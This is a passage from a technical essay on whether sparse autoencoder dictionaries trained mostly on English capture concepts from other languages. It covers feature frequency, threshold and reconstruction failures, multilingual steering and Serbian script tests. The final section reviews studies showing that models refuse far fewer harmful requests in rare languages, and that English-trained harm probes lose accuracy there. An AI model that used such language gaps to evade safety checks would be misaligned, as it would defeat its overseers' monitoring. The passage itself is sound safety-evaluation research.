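| 5% from L | 5×10⁻⁷ | about 2 million |
| L only | 10⁻⁵ | about 100,000 |

The Gemma dictionary that Qian and Scherrer used has about 262,000 features. Even if all of them were live, L would have to make up about 38 per cent of the training text to give the concept an even chance of getting a feature. The concept could appear a thousand times, which might be plenty to learn a feature from, and still be too rare to get one. These estimates are rough because they extend a rule that comes from one model and from concepts with common one-word English names.

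A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept that the model handles well. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary.

In that work, the dictionaries' training text was very similar to the model's, so it isn't clear which of the two determines whether a concept gets a feature. This matters for jeonse, which may be common in the model's training text but almost absent from the dictionary's. An experiment by Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, suggests that the dictionary's text matters. They further trained one version of a dictionary for a small Gemma model on general web text, and another only on the web passages most similar to physics papers. The second version had features for a considerably larger share of the rare words in physics papers. Both versions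 were for the same model, so its training can't explain the difference. But the test counted a word as covered if the logit lens showed that some feature strongly promoted it, which doesn't prove that the feature fires on the word's meaning.

Rarity seems to cause the same problem for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a vision model's dictionary that had no good feature for birds with purple underparts, probably because very few of the photographs showed such birds.

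A larger dictionary should reach rarer concepts, but it might use its extra features on common ones instead. Michaud and colleagues consider concepts that vary continuously, like a position on a circle, which a dictionary can keep dividing into finer pieces to lower its loss. In one simulation, where only the most common concept was of this kind, a dictionary with 100 million features covered just 3 million concepts. An English-trained dictionary could similarly use its extra features for fine distinctions in English. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries divide concepts this way. In their tests on artificial data, extra features soon stopped lowering the loss when the concept also varied in strength, and the same may be true of real models.

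### When the direction is present but the feature is silent

Suppose a feature for refundable deposits fires only when its raw score exceeds 1.5. The score is 2.0 when an English text mentions such a deposit and 1.4 when a text in L does, so the feature fires in English and stays at zero in L, although the concept's direction is present in both. These scores could arise if the concept contributes 2.2 in each language, the context and offset together contribute −0.2, and the language part contributes nothing in English and −0.6 in L.

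Training on several languages would discourage this, because the feature would be more useful if its score didn't depend on the language. But in English-only training, every example contains the same language part. Its contribution to the score is a constant, which the offset b can cancel. Nothing in the loss then depends on how the encoder row responds to a change of language. If the concept and context parts are equal, that change shifts the score by

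score in L − score in English = e·(z_L − z_English)

A slight misalignment can be enough to keep the feature from firing. If e has length 1 and the difference between the language parts has length 6, an angle of 96 degrees between them instead of 90 lowers the score by about 0.6. The shift can also raise the score. If the language part added 0.6, a feature that scores 1.0 on irrelevant English text would score 1.6 on similar text in L and fire even though the concept is absent.

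In real text, scores also vary from passage to passage. If the English scores follow a normal distribution around 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the feature misses 16 per cent of English cases. With the same spread around 1.4, it misses 58 per cent in L. So a constant shift would raise the miss rate, but the feature would still detect some cases. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.9 for text in L would bring the miss rate back to 16 per cent. If the dictionary lacked the direction, no threshold would help. One could therefore distinguish these two failures by checking whether the raw score in L is higher when the concept is present than when it is absent.

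Dictionaries that keep only the k largest scores have no fixed threshold, but they can have the same problem. They may discard a feature with a score of 1.4 because the language part has raised the scores of k unrelated features above 1.4.

### When the error hides the concept

The decoder has a similar weakness because it adds a constant c to every vector it rebuilds. Every training vector contains the English language part, z_English, so c can absorb it. If it does, c adds z_English even when the dictionary rebuilds a vector from L, which needs z_L instead. The dictionary then has to make up the difference, z_L − z_English, with features it learned for other purposes, or leave it in the reconstruction error.

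If the language causes unrelated features to fire, it becomes harder to tell which active features track the meaning. If the language difference stays in the error, it can hide a smaller error that matters more. Suppose a vector of length 20 has a concept part of length 1, and the dictionary leaves a language error of length 3. The reconstruction score that Qian and Scherrer use is then 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. If the dictionary also misses the concept completely, and the two errors are at right angles, the total error is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16 and the score is 0.84. A drop of 0.01 is too small to show that the concept is missing.

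There is some evidence that dictionaries trained mostly on English leave larger errors in other languages. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, reports how much worse the model predicts text when a dictionary's reconstructions replace the model's own vectors. Of the parts of the Pile tested, the dictionaries did best on maths problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. The researchers suspect this is because the dictionaries' training text was mostly English. But the test doesn't separate language from subject matter, and parliamentary debates may be harder to reconstruct than formulaic maths problems in any language.

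### What each picture predicts

The four conditions lead to different predictions depending on how the model represents meaning across languages:

| | Concept common in English | Concept composed of common parts | Concept absent from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-centred | Captured, because the vector is close to the English one | Parts captured, but the whole may look like the nearest English phrase | Blurred into an English neighbour, or kept in directions the dictionary lacks |
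| Language-neutral | Captured, unless the language part interferes | Parts captured, but the whole has no feature of its own | Missed, although the model's representation is neutral |
| Separate | Missed, except where the spaces overlap | Missed, because the parts also use foreign directions | Missed |

The patching experiments make completely separate spaces unlikely, but that picture is useful as an example of what total failure would look like.

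For common concepts, the English-centred picture is more favourable to an English-trained dictionary than the neutral one. In its strong version, the language part is already English in the middle layers, so it can't push the score below the threshold or add error. In the neutral picture, the language part still differs from English, so it can do both. The weak version, which Wendler and colleagues favour, is in between.

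Language neutrality therefore doesn't guarantee coverage, because it concerns how the model represents a concept and has no effect on how often the concept occurs in English. Suppose the concept part for jeonse is exactly the same in every language, including English. If the dictionary's training text never mentions jeonse, training still won't push the dictionary to learn a feature for it.

The layer should also matter. Several studies have found that languages share features most in the middle layers, so an English-trained dictionary should capture concepts from other languages better there than near the input or output, where vectors contain more language-specific information.

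### Concepts made of familiar parts

If a dictionary needs k features to represent a combination of k concepts, the sparsity penalty is kλ each time the combination occurs. A single feature for the whole would reduce this to λ, which lowers the average loss by

p·(k − 1)·λ

where p is now the frequency of the combination. When p is tiny, the feature is more useful elsewhere. A combination that is common in Korean but rare in English will therefore probably have no feature of its own in an English-trained dictionary.

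A dictionary with no feature for a concept can sometimes identify it through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of two features, one for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state, which together would identify New York City. For jeonse, a Korean lease with a large refundable deposit instead of monthly rent, features for renting, deposits and repayment might all activate. But they would also activate on an ordinary American lease with a security deposit. Unless another feature represented the absence of monthly rent, the dictionary could rebuild most of the vector for jeonse without any combination of features specific to it.

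The parts may also fail to fire properly in an unfamiliar combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data with known true directions. The training data contained some pairs of concepts, such as A with B and B with C, and the test used pairs left out of training, such as A with C. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on the new pairs, and more training data didn't solve the problem.

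To find the cause, the researchers replaced the encoder with a slower method that searches for the best combination of features for each vector separately. This barely helped when the method used the directions the autoencoder had learned. With the true directions, its output was enough to tell whether a concept was strongly present in about 97 per cent of cases with new pairs. The main problem was therefore that the autoencoders had learned the wrong directions.

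In English text about renting, deposits nearly always come with monthly rent. A dictionary could learn a single direction for both, which would work well for English leases but badly for jeonse, which has a deposit but no rent. It is unclear how often real dictionaries fail this way. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language, so they couldn't test for this failure on real text.

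### Is the concept blurred or only hidden?

If a concept is absent from English text, an English-centred model might represent it exactly like its nearest English neighbour. For jeonse, this could be an ordinary rental deposit:

z_jeonse = z_deposit

In that case, the layer has no distinct jeonse concept to capture. The dictionary's deposit feature fires, and the dictionary rebuilds the concept part without error. Training a new dictionary on Korean text wouldn't produce a separate jeonse feature at that layer.

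The model might instead keep the difference in a direction u that English text never uses:

z_jeonse = z_deposit + u

The deposit feature would fire here too, and u would stay in the error. If z_deposit has length 3, u has length 1, and the two are at right angles, the dictionary rebuilds 90 per cent of the squared length of the concept part. But it loses everything that distinguishes jeonse from a deposit. A dictionary trained partly on Korean text could learn u if jeonse were common enough there.

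An auditor who looks only at the active features can't tell these two cases apart. A better test is to train a simple classifier on the model's own vectors to distinguish Korean sentences about jeonse from Korean sentences about ordinary deposits. The sentences should describe the arrangement without naming it, so that the classifier can't rely on the word itself. If the classifier works on new sentences, the model's vectors contain the difference. If the English-trained dictionary still has no features that reflect it, the failure is in the dictionary.

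Even if the classifier fails, the model may still represent the concept distinctly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that a vector can contain information that no linear classifier can extract, because the model packs many concepts into few dimensions. They estimate that recovering 100 active concepts out of a million possible ones takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. A typical model has about 4,000 dimensions, which would be enough only for the non-linear method.

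One could also ask the model to explain jeonse. A correct explanation would show that the model can distinguish jeonse from an ordinary deposit, but not that the middle-layer vectors contain this difference. Later layers might supply it, just as April became Llama 2's answer for the start of the Japanese school year only in its late layers. In that case, a middle-layer dictionary could not capture the difference, and one would need a dictionary for a later layer.

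## Do dictionaries trained on several languages do better than English-only ones?

One obvious remedy for missing features is to add other languages to the dictionary's training text. How much this could change depends on how much of the existing dictionaries' training text is in English. *Multilingual Steering by Design*, by Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled test of this remedy. It states that most dictionaries are trained only on English text, but the dictionary developers' own reports only partly support this.

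Google trained the first Gemma Scope dictionaries on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, drawn from the same mixture as the original Gemma's pretraining text. *Gemma Scope* describes that mixture as mostly English but gives no figures. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the *Llama Scope* dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B on text sampled from SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, code, books, scientific papers and forum answers. They describe it by type of source, not by language.

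The newer suites are harder to classify because their developers' descriptions of the training text don't list its languages. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, then adapted some of the dictionaries to chat conversations. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen team, 2026) used in-house pretraining data, and its examples suggest that this included a good deal of Chinese. When a Qwen model mixed Chinese into an English answer, the team found a strongly active Chinese feature and removed the mixing by suppressing it. Another feature, for classical Chinese, changed the continuation of a modern Chinese story to a literary style. A dictionary trained only on English would probably not learn to separate classical Chinese from modern Chinese.

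Some dictionaries are trained only on English. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents dictionaries for the chat versions of Qwen3 that were trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of English educational web pages. The dictionaries for LLM-jp in *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), by contrast, were trained on equal amounts of Japanese and English Wikipedia. Andrylie and colleagues searched dictionaries that the research group EleutherAI had trained on text mainly in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Cohere Labs trained its dictionaries for Tiny Aya on 61 languages, though not on all of those the model supports.

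So "mostly English" describes Gemma Scope, and probably Llama Scope, better than "English only" does. The difference matters because even 1 per cent of a 4-billion-token training run would be 40 million tokens in other languages.

### A matched comparison

Al Ghussin and colleagues trained two sets of dictionaries for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set used English Wikipedia. The other used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including English, Spanish, Chinese, Maltese and Tibetan. Both sets had the same design, size, settings and number of training steps, so only the text differed. The training steps covered only about 123 million of the 2.1 billion tokens selected.

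They judged the dictionaries by how well they could steer a model's output into a chosen language. In one example, the model receives an English sentence and an instruction in Chinese to translate it, which would normally produce a Chinese translation. The researchers steer the output towards Russian instead:

1. They run sentences in all the languages through the model, encode the vectors with the dictionary, and average the feature strengths for each language.
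2. They subtract the average for all the other languages from the average for Russian. Call the result w.
3. While the model translates, they encode its vector h, add α·w to the feature strengths, and decode. The strength α is 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma.
4. They add back the original reconstruction error, h − ĥ, so that the model keeps whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild.

They repeated this for every pair of the 20 non-English languages, with about 1,000 sentences per language. A second task was to summarise 108 English articles in Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi or Turkish. A classifier identified the language of each output. Other scores measured the output's overlap in wording with a reference text (SpBLEU for translations, ROUGE-L for summaries) and its similarity in meaning (COMET and LaSE).

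### Choosing the layer

Al Ghussin and colleagues wanted to predict which layers would work best before they steered anything. For each layer, they computed one vector per language, again as that language's average minus the average of the others, and then the correlations between all these vectors. If λ₁ to λ₂₁ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, the two scores are

multilinguality = largest λ ÷ (λ₁ + … + λ₂₁)

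separability = 1 − multilinguality

Multilinguality is the share of the variation along a single axis. The researchers expected steering to work best where both scores are about one half because, they argue, the model has enough shared structure there to stay fluent and enough difference between languages to switch from one to another. In the models' own vectors, the scores reach this level at about layer 15 in Llama and at layers 14 and 23 in Gemma. The researchers tested five layers per model, and the new dictionaries mostly gave their best results at or near these layers.

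But a high multilinguality score doesn't have to mean that the languages share any meaning. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the rest, so a weighted sum of the vectors, with all weights positive, is zero, and they can't all point the same way. Suppose there are four languages, two with averages at +1 on some axis and two at −1. All four vectors then lie along that axis and multilinguality reaches its maximum of 1, although the languages have only split into two opposed groups. If the four averages were equally far from one another, the score would be 1/3. The scores may still be a useful guide to layers.

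### How large are the gains?

The table shows the multilingual dictionary's score minus the English-only dictionary's score at the layers the rule selects. All scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model and layer | Task | Output in the intended language | Overlap in wording | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 14 | translation | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Gemma, 23 | translation | +2.6 | +0.8 | +3.0 |
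| Llama, 13 | translation | −3.9 | +3.9 | +5.8 |
| Llama, 15 | translation | −4.0 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Gemma, 14 | summary | +5.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemma, 23 | summary | +1.0 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama, 13 | summary | +6.9 | +0.3 | −2.7 |
| Llama, 15 | summary | −14.0 | −2.5 | +3.3 |

The multilingual dictionaries do better in 18 of the 24 comparisons, often by very little. In Gemma, they mostly improve both language accuracy and translation quality. In Llama, the translations are better, but fewer are in the intended language at both selected layers. The Llama results therefore don't fully support Al Ghussin and colleagues' conclusion that multilingual training consistently improves both measures in both models. The tables give one result per dictionary, with no spread over repeated training runs, so it's hard to know whether a difference of one or two points would hold up in a second run.

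The paper's charts make the gains look larger because they show improvements over the public suites. For translation at layer 14 of Gemma, the multilingual dictionary scores 11.8 points higher than Gemma Scope on similarity in meaning, and the English-only dictionary scores 11.4 points higher, so nearly all of that gain must come from something other than the languages in the training text. On summaries at the same layer, Gemma Scope beats both new dictionaries on language accuracy and similarity in meaning.

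The Gemma Scope dictionaries may have been trained on at least as much non-English text as the multilingual ones. The multilingual dictionaries were trained on about 117 million non-English tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries of comparable size were trained on 4 billion tokens in total, so they would match that if 3 per cent of their text was in other languages. That text would probably have been spread unevenly across languages, with very little Maltese or Tibetan.

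### What does steering measure?

The four steering steps are equivalent to a single addition, because the decoder is linear. Adding α·w to the feature strengths changes the decoder's output by α·D·w, and adding back the error restores everything else:

steered vector = h + α·D·w

Here D·w is the average reconstruction of Russian text minus the average reconstruction of text in the other languages. A dictionary that rebuilt every vector perfectly would give the same steering vector as the model's own averages, even if none of its features meant anything. So the experiment measures how well a dictionary preserves the average difference between languages, which is closer to reconstruction coverage than to feature coverage. The raw results don't include steering with the model's own averages, so we can't tell whether using a dictionary helps.

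It may also explain why steering works here when Qian and Scherrer couldn't switch Gemma into English with up to 100 features. The vector w includes every feature whose average differs between languages, so it can represent a direction that a small set of features can't. But the two studies also used different models and prompts.

The experiment provides even less evidence about whether a dictionary captures concepts, because step 4 passes on any concept that the dictionary fails to rebuild. A dictionary with no feature for jeonse, the Korean rental arrangement, could be used to steer a sentence about it into Russian, and the model would still have all its original information about jeonse. The quality scores mostly reflect how much the steering damages the information already in the model.

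Keeping α fixed is also a problem because a dictionary might preserve the direction of the difference between Russian and the other languages but only, say, 70 per cent of its length. The model would then get a weaker push, which a larger α would correct. A weaker push would probably put fewer outputs into the intended language but damage the text less. The Llama translations show this pattern, so the multilingual vectors there may simply be shorter. At layer 6 of Gemma, the same α put 74 per cent of translations into the intended language with Gemma Scope and almost none with either new dictionary, which suggests that the size of the push varies a lot. Comparing each dictionary at its own best α would be fairer.

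### Why did Llama Scope fail?

Llama Scope hardly steered the model, with at most 2.4 per cent of its translations in the intended language across the five layers. Its separability was also low at every layer, well below that of the model's own vectors. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute this to both the English-skewed training text and the design of the dictionaries.

The training text can't be the main reason, because Qian and Scherrer's own English-only dictionary for the same model put 61 per cent of translations into the intended language at layer 15. Poor reconstruction is a more likely reason, since they also found that Llama Scope reconstructed the last tokens of their prompts badly. A technical error is also possible. He and colleagues trained the Llama Scope dictionaries on rescaled vectors, then adjusted the finished dictionaries to compensate. If another group's software handled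 that scale wrongly, the reconstructions would be bad in every language.

Low separability doesn't show that a dictionary lacks features for particular languages, either. Deng and colleagues found such features in ready-made dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. A correlation computed over tens of thousands of features depends mostly on the few with the largest values. If one very strong feature had a different average in each language, all the language vectors would lie close to a single axis, so separability would be near zero even if the dictionary also had a good feature for every language.

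### Reconstruction error by language

A more direct test would measure how well a dictionary rebuilds vectors from each language, but developers seldom report this. McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2 mainly on text like its training text, while He and colleagues tested Llama Scope on longer documents and a fine-tuned model. Gemma Scope did poorly on European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The languages may be part of the reason, but the proceedings also cover an unusual subject.

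Brinkmann and colleagues do give scores for separate languages. Four of the scores for their Llama 3 dictionary, which they trained on the mostly English Pile, appeared earlier. The full set covers web text in nine languages, on the same scale from 0 (vectors set to zero) to 1 (the model's own vectors):

| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| Indonesian | 0.92 |
| German | 0.90 |
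| Dutch | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Finnish | 0.86 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

The dictionary loses 7 per cent of the possible improvement in English and 19 per cent in Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues take the scores as a sign that the dictionary works well in other languages, which is fair for French and Indonesian. Script doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Japanese scores higher than Finnish and Turkish, which use the Latin alphabet. Finnish and Turkish both form long words by adding many endings, so the way the model splits words into tokens may matter.

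These scores show a gap between languages, but not that English training text caused it. Llama's predictions in Chinese might depend more on small details of the vector, so that an equally accurate reconstruction would hurt them more than it hurts predictions in English. To find out, one would need to repeat the measurement with a dictionary trained on more Chinese. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained their Aya dictionary on the Pile, so it can't be used for this comparison.

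The strength of feature activations also provides some indirect evidence. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that activations are 26 per cent weaker in medium- and low-resource languages than in high-resource ones at layer 6, and 20 per cent weaker at layer 25. We'd expect this if features learned from English had lower raw scores in other languages. But features would also fire more weakly if the model's vectors for these languages were shorter, even if the dictionary rebuilt them perfectly. The languages with weaker activations also tend to have worse benchmark results, so part of the weakness may come from the model rather than the dictionary.

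### What would English lose?

If the number of training tokens is fixed, adding Chinese text to a dictionary's training data means removing other text. The published work seems to contain no direct measurement of how much this degrades English features. Al Ghussin and colleagues never steer the output into English in their main tests, and their results tables contain no reconstruction scores.

A concept that occurs once per million tokens in English would appear about 123 times in 123 million English tokens. The 21-language mixture has only 5.9 million English tokens, so its English text would supply about 6 examples. If the concept is equally common in the other 20 languages, and the model represents it the same way in all of them, those languages would supply the other 117, and the dictionary would have as many examples to learn from. But an English idiom or a convention of American law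 would have only about 6 examples.

How much English features suffer therefore depends on how the model represents meaning. If the representation is language-neutral, mainly features specific to English should suffer. If each language instead had its own space, every English feature would lose about 95 per cent of its examples.

The size of the dictionary matters too. The Llama dictionaries in *Multilingual Steering by Design* have about 33,000 features. If all of them are live, the rule of thumb from *Scaling Monosemanticity* implies that a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature if it occurs about once in 33,000 training tokens. Those tokens are all English for the English-only dictionary, but English is only part of the multilingual dictionary's training text, so a concept found only in English would have to occur about once in 1,600 English tokens to have the same chance.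 Longer training would provide more examples of the concept, but lowering the required frequency would take a larger dictionary.

An equal split is an extreme choice, however. If 90 per cent of the 123 million tokens were English, the concept that occurs once per million tokens would still have about 111 English examples, and about 12 million tokens would be left for other languages. This might be a good compromise for features that fire across many languages, but 20 other languages would get only about 600,000 tokens each.

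Al Ghussin and colleagues have released both sets of dictionaries, so other researchers could run Brinkmann and colleagues' test on each set with English, Chinese and Tibetan text. Comparing the scores would show how much reconstruction quality the multilingual dictionaries lose on English and gain on Chinese and Tibetan. Researchers would need to test particular concepts separately to find out whether the multilingual dictionaries also gain features for them.

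## Does a feature found in English fire on the same meaning in another language?

Testing whether a single feature tracks a meaning requires texts that look different but mean the same thing. Translations aren't ideal, because a feature may not fire if the translator has shifted the meaning slightly. Serbian avoids much of this problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without losing anything. "Beograd" and "Београд" are the same word (Belgrade), but a model splits them into different tokens. If a feature fires on a Serbian sentence in one script but not the other, a difference in meaning can't be the reason.

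In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) took 300 sentences from news stories, instructional texts and travel guides, each in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Karne paired each version with a paraphrase, which a language model wrote and native speakers checked, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma-3-27B and used the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which have 16,384 features per layer, to record which features fired on the last token of each text.

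Overlap is again the number of features two texts share divided by the number active in either text (the Jaccard index). An average text has about 22 active features at layer 31, so an overlap of 0.38 there means that two texts share about 12 features. The table gives averages over all 62 layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
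| English and English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian sentence | all of these and meaning | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have about three times as much feature overlap as unrelated sentences do. The overlap peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which fits the earlier findings on where languages share features. Unrelated sentences usually differ in topic too, so some of the shared features may track only the topic. A stricter control would be a Russian sentence on the same topic that makes a different claim.

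Script matters less in larger models. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared 30 Serbian sentences written in both Latin and Cyrillic. The feature overlap between the two versions rose from 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.65 in the largest, while the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21.

### How often do labelled features miss?

A large overlap between sets doesn't tell us whether any particular feature is reliable. Karne therefore collected cases in which a feature fires on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and looked up the feature's label on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. Karne kept the labels that describe content, such as "diseases and conditions", and dropped those about spelling or a particular language. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the other versions of the sentence. The table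 gives the miss rate for each version:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features fail to fire on the Serbian text 30.1 per cent of the time on average, about four times as often as on the English paraphrases but only about twice as often as on the Russian originals. The gap in failure rate between Serbian and English grows from 6 percentage points at layer 16 to 23 at layer 53. The failure rates for the two scripts are equal at first and diverge in later layers.

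A layer 40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fires on a sentence about the visually impaired Polish skier Maciej Krezel in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian written in Cyrillic. Some features show the reverse pattern. For example, one labelled "diseases and conditions" fires on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about infectious diseases but not on the Latin version.

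The miss rate may grow with depth partly because early features are less specific. At layer 16, the chosen features also fire on 23 per cent of unrelated Russian sentences, and features that fire more broadly tend to miss less often. At layers 40 and 53, that figure is only 4 or 5 per cent. But the Serbian miss rate still rises from 24 to 30 per cent between those two layers, so specificity can't explain all of the growth.

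### What does a miss mean?

The comparison with English is biased by the way Karne chose the cases. Suppose that, for any given sentence, a feature works in each language with a probability of 0.75, independently of the others, and that where it works it fires on 93 per cent of wordings. If we keep only cases where it fired on the English sentence, we know that it works in English, so it misses just 7 per cent of English paraphrases. In Serbian it misses

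1 − 0.75 × 0.93 ≈ 30 per cent

These figures nearly match those for layer 53, even though the invented feature works equally well in both languages. If we had chosen the cases by their Serbian versions, English would have scored 30 per cent instead. Karne acknowledges that choosing cases by one language makes the measured gap an upper bound on the real one. Choosing features that fire in Serbian and Russian, then testing them on English, would show how much of the gap is real.

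The difference between the scripts is the firmer result because Karne chose the cases using one version in Latin letters and one in Cyrillic, neither of them Serbian.

Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92 per cent of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was present in the missed sentence in only 58 per cent. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was counted as missing the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiations over prisoners' demands. In cases like this, the label gives no reason to expect the feature to fire in any language, and the open question is why it fired in English and Russian. The 30.1 per cent is therefore better evidence that many labels describe only part of what makes a feature fire, and is not the share of relevant Serbian text that an auditor would overlook.

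The misses could be less serious than they look for two other reasons. Karne checked only the last token, and the "Olympic athletes" feature might well have fired earlier in the Cyrillic sentence, which an auditor would normally look at in full. Karne also points out that a more general feature, perhaps one for sport, may have fired instead. Neither possibility would be hard to check with the same data.

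### Is the fault in the model or in the dictionary?

The miss rates are higher for forms with less text. Karne cites estimates that English makes up 40 to 45 per cent of web pages, Russian 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian less than 0.3 per cent, with about 70 per cent of Serbian text in Latin letters. Google drew the text for Gemma Scope 2 from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data, so this order probably holds for the training text of both the dictionaries and the model. Karne's experiment therefore can't distinguish whether the model represents rare forms less well or the dictionaries were trained on too few of them.

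Results for smaller models weakly suggest that the model itself is part of the problem. With the same labelling model throughout, the Serbian miss rate at the deepest layer tested was 54 per cent for Gemma-3-1B, 33 per cent for the 12B model and 26 per cent for the 27B model. If the dictionaries' training text were the whole problem, we wouldn't expect model size to matter this much. But each model has its own dictionaries, and these may differ in quality.

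A controlled comparison would use two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model, identical except that one was trained on plenty of Serbian in both scripts. If the extra misses in Cyrillic disappeared with that dictionary, the cause would be the training text. If they remained, the classifier test suggested earlier for jeonse could show whether the model's own vectors contain the concept in Cyrillic sentences. Al Ghussin and colleagues' matched dictionaries could be used to compare training texts in the languages they cover. Checking the raw scores behind the misses would also show how many are threshold failures like the one in the refundable-deposit example.

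### Hindi in Latin letters

A script overlap of 0.73 seems to conflict with *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). They converted text in languages such as Hindi into Latin letters and compared the neurons and dictionary features associated with each version. The overlap was mostly below 0.3, and the overlap with English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of neurons and features. Overlap was also low in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which can translate romanised text reasonably well, so the cause wasn't simply a failure to understand the text.

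Verma and colleagues looked only at units that fire mainly for one language, while Karne counted every active feature. If a sentence activates 20 features in each script, of which 17 are shared and 3 are script-specific, the overlap of all features is 17/23, or 0.74, but the overlap of the script-specific features is zero. In an experiment that supports this reading, Verma and colleagues replaced the activity of neurons associated only with Hindi in its native script with average values from English text. A small Llama model then continued Hindi text in fluent English, which suggests that these neurons control the form of the output more than its meaning.

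Serbian readers see both scripts every day, whereas Hindi text that a program has converted into Latin letters is rare. Karne argues that the conversion therefore changes how natural the text is, as well as its script. This is still a realistic case for an auditor, because many people type Hindi in Latin letters. A feature that works on Serbian in both scripts might not work on their messages.

*The Latin Substrate* reports that simple classifiers can hardly distinguish native from romanised versions of the same sentences in the early layers but do so almost perfectly in later ones. This separation between scripts grows with depth, as does the gap between Cyrillic and Latin in Karne's miss rates.

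### Do safety probes built on English transfer?

A probe is a simple classifier trained directly on a model's vectors. It doesn't use a dictionary, so when it fails in another language, the dictionary can't be the cause. The best-studied case is detecting harmful requests.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 88 per cent of harmful requests in ten languages that are common on the web, but only 44 per cent in six rare ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. To find out whether the models failed to recognise the harm, they computed a harmfulness direction from the ten common languages:

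v = average vector for harmful requests − average vector for harmless requests

They scaled v to length one and scored each new request by h·v. The AUC of this score is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many where the models usually complied, so the direction carried over to most languages. But harmful requests in the rare languages had lower scores, so a threshold chosen on the common languages often worked badly. This is the threshold failure described earlier, in real models. One or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

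Balani and Panda think that this test was too easy. A harmful request and an ordinary instruction differ in style as well as in harm, so a probe can do well by picking up the style. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), they trained probes on English alone and tested them on an easy set of this kind and on a hard set, in which the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

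| Language | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Aya Expanse, a model designed for many languages, gave similar results. An English-trained probe can therefore look perfect in Amharic but perform near chance once style no longer predicts the answer.

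Balani and Panda conclude that the models' representation of harm gets worse in rare languages. Their results don't quite establish this, because they never trained a probe on Amharic. The model might represent harm clearly in Amharic, but along a different direction from the one an English-trained probe uses. Translation errors could also explain the result, since they translated the prompts with a fairly small model, and one wrong word can remove the difference between a harmless request and its harmful counterpart. As a check, they translated the prompts back into English and measured the overlap with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This makes generally poor translation a less likely explanation, but a single wrong word would barely change the overlap score. The paper also describes its hard set inconsistently.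 In one place it defines the "harmful" prompts as safe requests written to look unsafe. If that were literally true, the probe would be detecting something other than harm.

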